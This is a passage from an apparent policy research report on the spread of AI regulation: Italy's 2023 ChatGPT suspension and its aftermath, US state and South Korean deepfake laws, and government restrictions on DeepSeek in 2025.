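Canada's federal privacy commissioner announced an investigation on 4 April, citing a complaint that OpenAI had collected and used personal information without consent, and three provincial offices joined it in May. France's CNIL said on 11 April that it was looking into several complaints. Spain's authority opened a preliminary investigation on 13 April, and Germany's federal commissioner said that Germany could follow Italy in suspending ChatGPT (Sterling, 2023, *Europe Data Protection Board creates task force on ChatGPT*, Reuters), though it did not do so.

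The later responses came from Asia. Japan's privacy commission warned OpenAI in early June not to collect sensitive data without people's permission. In late July South Korea's commission fined the company 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for reporting the March leak too late. The leak had exposed the data of 687 people in South Korea.

Italy probably influenced some of this activity. The clearest evidence is a European Data Protection Board statement of 13 April, which recorded that the board's members had discussed the Italian action and decided to launch a task force on ChatGPT to cooperate and exchange information on possible enforcement (EDPB, 2023). Gizmodo reported that Spain had asked the board to take up the subject a week earlier, within days of the Italian order.

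The case for Italian influence is weaker in the other countries. Canada's inquiry began with a complaint that someone could have filed without Italy's example. South Korea penalized OpenAI for its handling of the data leak, which directly affected South Korean citizens. It would have had grounds to do so even if the Garante had done nothing.

No government suspended ChatGPT because of Italy's order. The service was already unavailable in several countries, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, before the Garante acted. In the first two weeks of April, officials elsewhere learned that a suspension could get a company's attention. OpenAI complied at once, asked for talks within days and negotiated instead of suing. If authorities mainly copy whatever has just proved legally and politically possible, some of them would probably have suspended ChatGPT too.

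### Why the suspension stayed Italian

OpenAI's concessions gave other European authorities much of what they could have won with their own orders. The Garante had required the new tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI gave the opt-out form to all European users, as Privacy Laws & Business noted. The Garante's statement on ChatGPT's return, quoted by the Italian news agency ANSA (2023), describes extra information for European users and non-users and, in some cases, for people outside Europe. A French or Spanish suspension in May would have cut off millions of people to demand changes that OpenAI had already made for them.

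The board announced the task force on 13 April, a day after the Garante published its conditions and less than two weeks after ChatGPT went offline in Italy. An authority that joined could respond to public concern without blocking ChatGPT, and had a reason to wait for a common position. An unnamed source at a national watchdog told Reuters that member states hoped to align their policies after Italy's move, but that this would take time.

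Alignment took time. The task force reported in May 2024, thirteen months later, whereas the Italian order, its conditions and the service's return had together taken 29 days. The law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* notes that the board called the task force's conclusions "preliminary views". Accuracy was the issue on which OpenAI had offered least. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reported that the task force found the company's measures helped people avoid misreading ChatGPT's output but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

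The dates are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. An authority that thought the Italian order excessive would also have opened an inquiry, joined the task force and left the service running. Both motives probably played a part. Either way, the outcome matches what Shipan and Volden found for American cities, where imitation came early or not at all. By the time OpenAI had made its concessions and returned to Italy, it was too late for other countries to copy the suspension.

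### What the block cost Italian users

Because the suspension came without warning and applied only in Italy, it gave economists a natural experiment. Two teams used it to estimate how losing ChatGPT affects an economy. Both used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in a similar unaffected group over the same days. The result is an estimate of the suspension's effect, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

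Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published an early estimate of the block's effect on programmers in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* on 20 April, while the block was still in force. They followed about 8,200 users of GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Their preferred measure of output was releases, which are finished versions of programs that others can download. On an average day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release. In Italy, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points on the first two working days of the block, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of a 50% drop in output. The effect was gone by Wednesday. Users without an organisation showed no change, and neither group showed a significant change in broader measures of activity.

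Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. The new paper added Spain to the comparison, raised the sample to more than 36,000 users and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Italian users did close roughly a third fewer "issues" (bug reports and tasks logged on a project), though from a low average. Less experienced programmers, defined as those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed, but the effect then shrank.

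Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners lost more time to ChatGPT's coding mistakes than they saved with its help, but concede that it may simply have distracted them. Their data cannot settle this because they do not show who used ChatGPT. The study also does not measure the effect of losing all AI coding help, since GitHub Copilot and rival chatbots kept working in Italy. The eight days fell just before Easter, although the effect did not appear when Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the test on the same week of 2022. They have since withdrawn the 50% figure, so it is not a sound estimate of the suspension's effect.

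The evidence that people evaded the block is firmer. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale on the first working day, and by 21 points on average over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of language models in software development, found the same jump in VPN searches and a return to normal once the service came back. These figures can't show how many people got round the block, because they cover all internet users and searching for a VPN doesn't mean using one. They do indicate that people got round it, so the output studies probably understate the effect of a fully effective block.

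*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) sorted Italian companies by how exposed their business was to generative AI and compared them with matched firms elsewhere in Europe. During the block, share prices of the more exposed Italian companies fell about 9% relative to those of the less exposed ones, with larger losses among smaller firms. Analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, a sign that investors had less information.

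The 9 per cent figure is relative, so it does not mean that the Italian stock market fell by that much. It reflects what investors expected in early April, when nobody knew whether the block would last weeks or years, or whether Germany would impose one too. Lost output can hardly explain it, because little changed among programmers and people could easily evade the block. Other news that month may also have moved the shares of AI-exposed firms, which is hard to rule out when studying a single event in one country. The version of the paper published in 2025, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, focuses on the analysts. It makes a tighter comparison, between Italian and foreign analysts covering the same company. The Italian analysts used AI less during the block and issued fewer forecasts.

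Neither team tried to measure how the suspension benefited people's privacy, so their results cover only part of its effects. The results also came too late to be the reason other governments held back. The first paper appeared a week after the EDPB set up its task force, and the share-price study appeared six months later.

### The fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. It brought formal charges in January 2024 and decided on 2 November to fine OpenAI €15 million, which it announced on 20 December. One ground was that OpenAI had never notified the authority of the leak. According to the Garante (2024), the company had also trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly and had not provided for age checks. The privacy risk assessment that OpenAI gave the Garante in May 2023 was dated 19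 May, and even its first draft came nearly three months after ChatGPT's launch. The authority also penalised OpenAI for the failed information campaign and ordered a new six-month campaign across radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

OpenAI appealed to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the ordinary court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company guarantee the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the whole decision on the sole ground that the Garante had no longer been the right authority to make it.

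OpenAI told the court that it had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised that company as OpenAI's establishment in the EU on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had brought its charges and nearly nine months before the fine. This made Ireland the lead authority under the one-stop shop. The GDPR does not specify what happens to a case already under way, so the judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made.

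The Garante had tried to divide the case by passing to the Irish regulator the violations it considered still in progress and keeping those it considered finished before February 2024. The judge found no legal basis for this split. She added that it would force a court to decide what kind of violation had occurred before deciding which authority could investigate it. She also pointed out that other national authorities had sent the Irish regulator their entire files on the same conduct.

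The ruling left the Garante's accusations untested. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed in June that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described European enforcement after the ruling as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors".

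The court did not review the emergency order of March 2023, and its reasoning does not undermine that order, because no authority had lead responsibility for OpenAI at the time. The Garante can still suspend a chatbot whose maker has no base in the EU, and it issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. To act against OpenAI, it must now go through the Irish data protection authority except in an emergency. ChatGPT has been available in Italy since 28 April 2023, and the Irish authority is responsible for deciding whether OpenAI trained it lawfully.

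## Deepfake laws in the United States and South Korea, 2019 to 2025

Statutes leave more written evidence of copying than emergency orders like Italy's. The American states are a good place to look for it because fifty legislatures can each write their own law on the same subject. By July 2025, 47 of them had passed at least one law on deepfakes, according to *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025), a press release from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

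A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, of something that never happened. Most of the laws cover either election deepfakes, which show candidates saying or doing things they never said or did, or sexual deepfakes, which are intimate images, videos or recordings of real people made without their consent.

### The laws that came before the scandals

California, Texas and Virginia passed the first state deepfake laws in 2019, according to *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025), a study of 319 bills that state legislators proposed from 2019 to 2024. Virginia extended its existing offence of sharing intimate pictures without consent to cover fake ones. Texas made it illegal to publish a deceptive video within 30 days of an election with intent to influence the result. California passed one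 law on sexual deepfakes and another, AB 730, that prohibited distributing "materially deceptive" recordings of a candidate, with actual malice, within 60 days of an election (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Two New California Laws Tackle Deepfake Videos in Politics and Porn*, 2019).

These legislators were mostly responding to a warning about what might happen. The law firm notes that a common illustration of the danger was a fake video of Barack Obama voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele. Congress acted for similar reasons in December 2019. According to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), the first federal law on the subject called for reports on foreign deepfakes and set up a prize for research into detecting them.

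Little happened in the next three years. Washington, Minnesota and Michigan passed election deepfake laws in 2023, bringing the total to five states. Pluribus News' *Deepfake legislation gains momentum as lawmakers seek to curb AI misuse* dates the increase to ChatGPT's release in November 2022, after which ordinary people could easily make convincing fakes.

### Two scandals in January 2024

On 21 January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's presidential primary two days later. A few days later, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X and drew tens of millions of views.

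Within three weeks of the robocall, on 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telemarketing calls. Callers who use one therefore generally need the recipient's consent in advance. The FCC could act this quickly because it was interpreting an existing law and had already opened an inquiry into AI calls the previous November. It also fined the man behind the calls $6 million under its caller ID rules, and New Hampshire prosecutors charged him with 26 crimes, including voter suppression (Larkin, *Regulating Election Deepfakes*, 2025). A jury acquitted him in June 2025.

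Congress was slower to pass a law. Within a week of the Swift images, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, but it had not become law by the end of 2025. President Donald Trump signed a different bill, the Take It Down Act, on 19 May 2025. It makes publishing intimate images of someone without consent a crime, whether the images are real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Its sponsors highlighted the cases of high school students rather than celebrities. One student, Elliston Berry, who had found explicit fakes of herself spreading among her classmates, attended the signing, according to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had warned that the bill threatened free expression and due process.

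### Whether the scandals started the wave

New Hampshire legislators introduced HB 1596, an election deepfake bill, on 15 December 2023, five weeks before the robocall, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. The legislature passed the bill six months after the call, but the call could not have prompted its introduction.

New Hampshire was one of seven states with election deepfake bills already pending on 22 December 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *More States to Push Laws Banning AI Election Deepfakes in 2024* (2023). The *Tracker* of state election deepfake bills kept by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, shows that Florida, New York, Wisconsin and New Hampshire all passed election deepfake laws by August 2024, though three of the four did so through a different bill from the one Bloomberg Law listed. Illinois, New Jersey and South Carolina had still not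 passed such a law at the end of 2025, despite the robocall.

Adoption did speed up in 2024. Twelve states passed their first election deepfake law between March and May, more than twice as many as in the previous five years combined, and four more followed later that year. Larkin calls the robocall a catalyst for many states, and the sponsors of at least one bill cited it. *Romer Bill Would Combat Use of Deep Fake Technology in Elections* (2024), a March announcement from Delaware House Democrats, gives the fake Biden call as a reason for the bill.

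It is hard to credit the robocall for the whole rush, because 2024 was also a presidential election year, and legislators who wanted a law in force by November had to pass it in the spring anyway. The software industry group BSA (2024) found 407 AI bills in 41 states by 7 February, 211 of them introduced in January. *BSA Tracked More Than 407 AI-Related Bills Across the US* (Addison, 2024) put the number about deepfakes at 192. These counts don't show how many bills the scandals prompted, because many state legislatures open in January and both scandals came in the last eleven days of the month.

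The legislative calendar also partly explains why seven states passed their first election deepfake law in 2025, after the election. Three of them, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, have legislatures that meet only in odd-numbered years, as Yanora (2024) points out in *Ballotpedia launches Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Legislation Tracker*. Their 2025 regular sessions were the first since the robocall, so dates alone would make these states look like late followers even though they had no earlier chance to act.

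The bills most likely came from concern that had been growing since 2022. The robocall and the approaching election together probably got more of them passed, and sooner, by opening what Kingdon calls a policy window for proposals that were already written.

The effect of the Swift images is harder to assess. According to Pluribus News, they drew more attention to an existing issue. South Dakota's governor signed a law against AI-generated child abuse images on 12 February 2024, too soon for the scandal to have inspired it. The biggest jump in sexual deepfake laws came a year later.

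### How many laws, and why the counts differ

Ballotpedia has counted the states with each type of law since 2019. The figures come from Yanora, Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) and its reference page, *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

| Date | States with a sexual deepfake law | States with an election deepfake law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 29 | 17 |
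| January 2025 | 32 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 28 |
| January 2026 | 46 | 28 |

Other organisations publish different numbers, mostly because they count different things. Ballotpedia counts a state as having a sexual deepfake law if it has any law on explicit deepfakes, even one that covers only images of children. MultiState, a lobbying and legislative tracking firm, reports in *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) that only "over half" of states have made nonconsensual explicit deepfakes a crime. Fichtner and Strader's *Criminalizing Deepfakes* (2026) counts 89 criminal laws in 41 states, covering all kinds of deepfake, as of 19 May 2025. Public Citizen's *Tracker* of sexual deepfake bills marks whether each one protects everyone or only minors. In October 2025 it listed enacted laws in 46 states, and only those in Mississippi and West Virginia were limited to protecting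 minors.

Counts of new deepfake laws also depend on the cut-off date. Ballotpedia had counted 64 in 2025 by 10 July, while MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives 67 for the whole year. An earlier MultiState update, *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*, gave 68.

Counts of bills vary far more than counts of laws. Ballotpedia recorded 294 deepfake bills in the first half of 2024 and an average of 28 a year before that, for a total of more than 430 since 2019. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo found 319 over a slightly longer period. Ballotpedia's very broad definition includes studies, resolutions, and bills about fraud or court evidence, which probably explains much of the gap. The starting date is also partly a choice, because some states have outlawed computer-generated child abuse images since the 1990s. Ballotpedia includes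 laws with that wording only if legislators introduced them in 2019 or later.

The overall trend is still clear. Ballotpedia finds that states passed 82% of their deepfake laws in 2024 and the first half of 2025, which works out to about 31 laws from 2019 through 2023 and about 79 in 2024 alone.

### Tracing the borrowed wording

In February 2024 Matt Lenz, who directed state lobbying for BSA, told Axios (*States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week*, 2024) that "a lot of the deepfake language is similar across states" and that his group was seeing a lot of coordination. The election laws do use similar language, and their texts show where some of it came from.

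Much of the wording of state election deepfake laws passed through Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications*, a bill the group drafted for legislators to adopt. Public Citizen also provides legislators with experts to help adapt its drafts, according to its *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers*. The definition of a banned deepfake is the easiest part to trace. The recording must look to a reasonable person like something that really happened, and it must leave that person with a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the one the original would give. The earliest laws required both.

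| Text | What it bans | Test | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California law, 2019 | "Materially deceptive audio or visual media" | Both halves | 60 days before an election |
| Washington law, 2023 | "Synthetic media" | Both halves | All year |
| Public Citizen's model bill | "A deceptive and fraudulent deepfake" | Either half | 90 days |
| New Hampshire bill, December 2023 | "A deceptive and fraudulent deep fake" | Either half | 90 days |
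| Delaware law, October 2024 | "Deep fake" | Either half | 90 days |

The model bill appears to be compiled from earlier state laws. Its definition of synthetic media nearly matches the one in the Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to defining synthetic media in campaigns for elective office* (2023), including a reference to "generative adversarial network techniques", which make fake images by setting two neural networks against each other. Newer image generators had largely replaced these techniques by 2024. The bill's penalties follow Minnesota's 2023 law, which set separate levels for repeat offenders, people who intend to cause violence, and everyone else.

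The original version of New Hampshire's bill, *Requiring a disclosure of deceptive artificial intelligence usage in political advertising* (2024), matches the model almost word for word, including the rule that a long audio message must repeat its warning every two minutes. The legislature then rewrote the definitions, but not thoroughly. The enacted law, *Synthetic Media and Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes*, lets candidates sue over "a deceptive and fraudulent deepfake" but no longer defines that term. It also defines synthetic media but never uses the term in its rules.

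Delaware's law, Chapter 487 of the *Laws of Delaware*, also contains wording left over from earlier texts. Its satire exemption covers satirical "materially deceptive audio or visual media," a phrase the law does not define. California used the phrase in 2019, and the model bill had picked it up. Gilardi's example of Venezuelan officials who copied references to the Mexican constitution is the same kind of evidence. Delaware's sponsors cited the robocall as their reason for acting and took much of their text from a bill that drew on other states' laws. By the definition of copycat regulation, the form of the Delaware law was copied even if the decision to legislate was not.

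Legislators can find such texts through staff surveys, as in Montana. In January 2024 a committee there added AI to its study of election security, and in March it asked for examples of how others define a deepfake. The staff paper *Use of AI in Elections* (Power 2024) presented the Public Citizen text alongside statutes and bills from seven states. Montana passed its law a year later. In June 2024 Wyoming's legislative staff produced a similar paper, *Survey of deep fake and synthetic media legislation* (Wangen 2024).

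Copying was far from universal, though. Larkin compared 18 election laws and found that they used five different main terms for the material they regulated. Arizona used "digital impersonation" and Indiana used "fabricated media". Only five of the laws, those of Delaware, Hawaii, Idaho, New Hampshire and Washington, mention generative adversarial networks. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo call the overall approach fragmented.

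The shared wording came from a Public Citizen text based on California's, Washington's and Minnesota's laws, so these earlier states influenced the later ones indirectly. The later states seem to have been learning how to write a law more than following a neighbour they admired.

### Election laws in court

The First Amendment, which protects political speech most strongly, was an obstacle to election deepfake laws in the United States. Law360's *Tracking Early State Legislative Efforts To Curb Deepfakes* (2019) reported that Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, had argued that neither of California's first two bills would violate it. A federal judge took a different view of the state's later deepfake laws.

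On 17 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California bills. AB 2839 banned deceptive election recordings for 120 days before a vote, and AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label them. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, sued the same day. Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 two weeks later, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck down both laws, ruling that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. California appealed on 19 September 2025.

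On 30 January 2026, a court struck down Hawaii's law on election deepfakes in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. The law made it a crime to recklessly distribute materially deceptive media at the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people vote, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The ban applied from February of an election year until the general election, about nine months. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), the legal scholar Clay Calvert called the law overly broad.

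The first California ruling also led to diffusion, as legislators in other states learned from California's defeat. *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found that most legislators writing bills in 2025 chose to require labels on deepfakes rather than ban them, since no federal court had yet blocked a labelling rule. Labelling may not protect their laws for long. AB 2839 already allowed satirists to publish if they labelled their work, and in the August judgment Mendez held that the law both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

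Authorities have hardly used the election laws. Larkin found no apparent prosecutions under them during the 2024 elections. New Hampshire's justice department had told legislators that its election unit, when fully staffed, had two lawyers, two investigators and a paralegal, and no software for telling fake recordings from real ones.

### Why sexual deepfake laws spread further

Legislators in every state introduced a bill on sexual deepfakes in 2025, according to MultiState. Election deepfake laws also had support from both parties, but the governors of Louisiana and Virginia vetoed such bills. The number of states with an election deepfake law did not grow in the second half of 2025.

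The free speech argument is weaker when a deepfake has an identifiable victim. Mendez wrote that California could have targeted false speech that causes "legally cognizable harms", and a fake nude picture of a classmate fits that description much better than a misleading joke about a candidate. The First Amendment still limits laws on sexual content. In 2002 the Supreme Court found parts of a federal law on computer-generated child abuse images too broad, and Congress rewrote it the following year.

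Legislators also had less to write. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* notes that many states extended existing statutes to AI-made images, while Louisiana and some others wrote separate laws. Adding a few words to a familiar offence is easy to vote for. The amended laws can also look alike because the old offences already did, so copying is harder to detect than in the election laws. Public Citizen has a model bill on this subject too, and slides filed with the Alaska Legislature link to it, but Alaska had not passed a law by October 2025.

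The newest of these laws cover more than the people who make and share the images. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue developers whose image generators lack reasonable safeguards, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which matches the federal law and 63 state laws to the technologies they regulate. Minnesota targeted nudification tools, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual deepfakes.

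### South Korea's amendment of September 2024

South Korea changed its law in about a month. In late August 2024, Korean media reported that members of Telegram chat groups were making and trading sexual deepfakes of women and girls they knew, many of them pupils, students and teachers. Some groups were organised by school or university. President Yoon Suk Yeol called for a crackdown, and the police opened an investigation into Telegram itself. On 26 September, the National Assembly passed amendments to the law on sexual crimes, which took effect in October.

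South Korea's amendments made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,000). They also raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing them from five years to seven, and removed the need to prove that the maker meant to distribute them.

South Korea could act quickly in 2024 partly because it had already made sexual deepfakes a specific offence in 2020, after the exposure of the "Nth Room", a network that blackmailed women and girls into producing sexual videos and sold the videos on Telegram. Legislators only had to tighten an existing offence, much as Virginia had done in 2019. South Korea's parliament could also change the law nationwide in a single vote, whereas the American states needed six years and dozens of separate votes to achieve the same.

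There is little sign that other countries drew on the Korean law. Three similar measures began before the Korean amendments existed. Britain's government announced plans in April 2024 to make creating sexual deepfakes an offence, American senators introduced the Take It Down Act that June, and Australia's parliament passed a law against sharing sexual deepfakes in August. None of the three includes the most distinctive Korean provision, which punishes people who only watch sexual deepfakes.

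## Restrictions on DeepSeek in 2025

Governments on four continents restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025, mostly before anyone had shown that it had harmed a user. Its sudden popularity prompted the restrictions. In January 2025 its developer, a Hangzhou company founded in 2023, released a model called R1 and said it matched the best American models at a fraction of their cost. By 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's American download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $589 billion in market value that day.

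*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a review of the official response, notes that DeepSeek's privacy policy disclosed that the company stored users' data in China and did not mention the GDPR. Evidence of specific failings came later. On 11 February Virginia's governor cited research that had found code in the app that could send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. Six days later South Korean officials said that DeepSeek had passed user data to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. By then Italy, Taiwan and Australia had acted. Birkland's definition of a focusing event covers this case only because it includes events that reveal the possibility of harm.

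Data protection authorities asked whether DeepSeek treated its users lawfully, while security officials asked whether civil servants should enter any information into a service subject to the Chinese government's authority. But press reports often presented the restrictions as a single series. Agence France-Presse's *South Korea ministries block DeepSeek's access* (2025), for example, linked South Korean ministries' decision to block DeepSeek to a query from the country's privacy regulator.

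| Date in 2025 | Who acted | Measure | Legal basis | Could changes by DeepSeek end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 24 January | US agencies and states | Bans on official devices and networks | Memos, executive orders and, in Kansas, a statute | Unlikely; many cited ties to China's government |
| 30 January | Italy's Garante | Order to stop processing Italian users' data | GDPR | Possibly |
| 31 January and 3 February | Taiwan's digital ministry, then its premier | Ban across the public sector | 2019 rules on products that endanger cyber security | No; the ground was Chinese origin |
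| 4 February | Australia's Department of Home Affairs | Ban on federal devices and systems | Protective Security Policy Framework | Unlikely; the ground was exposure to a foreign government's orders |
| 5 and 6 February | South Korean ministries and police | Blocks on work computers | Internal instructions | The police said yes, once they had verified its security |
| 15 February | South Korea's privacy commission | Agreed halt to new downloads | Personal Information Protection Act | Yes; downloads resumed on 28 April |
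| 27 June | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Request that Apple and Google consider blocking the app | Digital Services Act | Yes, but neither company blocked it |

### Privacy regulators in Europe

On 28 January the Garante (2025) gave the two companies that run DeepSeek 20 days to explain how they collected and used personal data. They replied almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. In a statement of 30 January, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante called this answer "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered an immediate stop to the processing of Italian users' data. DeepSeek had already withdrawn its app from Italian stores, but its website and installed copies of the app still worked.

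The Garante used the same GDPR power against DeepSeek as it had against ChatGPT. Lawyers disagree about how long the order lasts. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* calls it definitive, while the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen understood it to apply until the authority had carried out its investigation. OpenAI had sought talks at once, but DeepSeek began by denying that the Garante had authority over it, which left little to negotiate.

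By mid-February regulators in ten other EU countries had asked questions, opened inquiries or warned users, and consumer groups in Belgium, Portugal and Spain had filed complaints. Christakis and Raj record no order like Italy's from any of the ten. Since DeepSeek had conceded very little, this casts some doubt on the explanation that nobody copied the ChatGPT suspension because OpenAI's concessions had already given the other authorities much of what they wanted. On 12 February the European Data Protection Board again offered an alternative to acting alone by widening its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement generally. The authorities may also have doubted that a company with no European office would obey them, after Clearview had not.

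DeepSeek did comply with one narrow demand. The GDPR requires a foreign company that serves people in the EU to name a representative there, whom users and regulators can contact. Greece's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to do so on 21 May, and a week later the company named a firm in Vienna. Naming a representative does not give a company a main establishment in the EU, so the one-stop shop still did not apply and each national authority could continue its own case.

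On 6 May, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China or bring its processing into line with the GDPR. When DeepSeek did not comply, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google for review as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms do not have to remove content reported this way, and both companies kept the app.

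Christakis and Raj also doubt Berlin's legal argument, which relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data out of the EU. Under the board's guidelines, those rules do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from users in Europe. The Garante had relied on the duty to keep data secure, which applies whether the company collects the data directly or receives it through a transfer.

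### South Korea's halt to new downloads

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission made more progress with a milder measure, sending DeepSeek a list of questions on 31 January. A week later it said that nobody had confirmed a specific risk and that it had not opened a formal investigation, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*. Meanwhile, specialists were analysing the app's traffic.

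The commission's finding that user data was reaching ByteDance, together with DeepSeek's own admissions, led to the halt. DeepSeek appointed a Korean law firm as its agent on 10 February and admitted that it had partly neglected Korean law when it launched worldwide. (Christakis and Raj date the admission to 31 January, but The Korea Times' *Gov't ministries block access to DeepSeek due to security concerns* (2025) reported on 6 February that the company had not yet replied.) The commission then recommended a pause, and DeepSeek agreed. Its app was removed from Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed available, because blocking access would have been difficult, a commission official said in Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

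The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent (Radio Free Asia, *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). The data included the text users typed, which went to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. The commission estimated that this might have affected 1.5 million users. That figure is 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, so it probably counts regular users many times.

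During the inspection, DeepSeek stopped sending typed text to Volcano, added age checks, wrote a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of having their text used for training. The commission let the company decide when it was ready to return, and downloads resumed on 28 April. Officials had not yet verified that Volcano had deleted the text it already held, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

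OpenAI had offered users across Europe the training opt-out that Italy demanded. DeepSeek did not extend its Korean opt-out in the same way, and Christakis and Raj found no clear equivalent for Europeans in its December 2025 policy. They suggest that DeepSeek took the Korean commission more seriously because the commission had once ordered a company to destroy AI models, and that Korea may have mattered more commercially than any single European country. Both explanations are guesses about the company's motives. A simpler factor may be how specific the request was, since DeepSeek also complied quickly in Greece when the regulator asked for one specific thing.

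### Bans on official devices and the TikTok precedent

Security officials could restrict DeepSeek without finding that it had broken a law. *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, gives as its main reason that "DeepSeek AI is a Chinese product". The ministry issued its warning on 31 January under 2019 rules restricting products that endanger national cyber security. Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a full ban for government agencies on 3 February, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The ban also covered public schools, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure. An opposition legislator objected that such a broad ban could hinder research and teaching.

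Stephanie Foster, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, decided that DeepSeek posed an "unacceptable level of security risk", according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. Foster cited the amount of data the company collected and the risk that a foreign government could demand it. Christakis and Raj date the order banning DeepSeek from government devices to 25 February, but the department's official list, *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, gives 4 February.

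South Korea's interior ministry told government bodies on 4 February to be careful with generative AI. According to Reuters' *South Korean ministries block DeepSeek on security concerns, officials say* (2025), officials said the notice covered ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek. The next day, the foreign, defence and trade ministries blocked only DeepSeek, and the science and environment ministries and the police followed on 6 February. The police said their block would last "until its security is verified", a condition that DeepSeek could in principle meet. The privacy commission's agreement with DeepSeek concerned the public app, so it did not require any ministry to lift its block.

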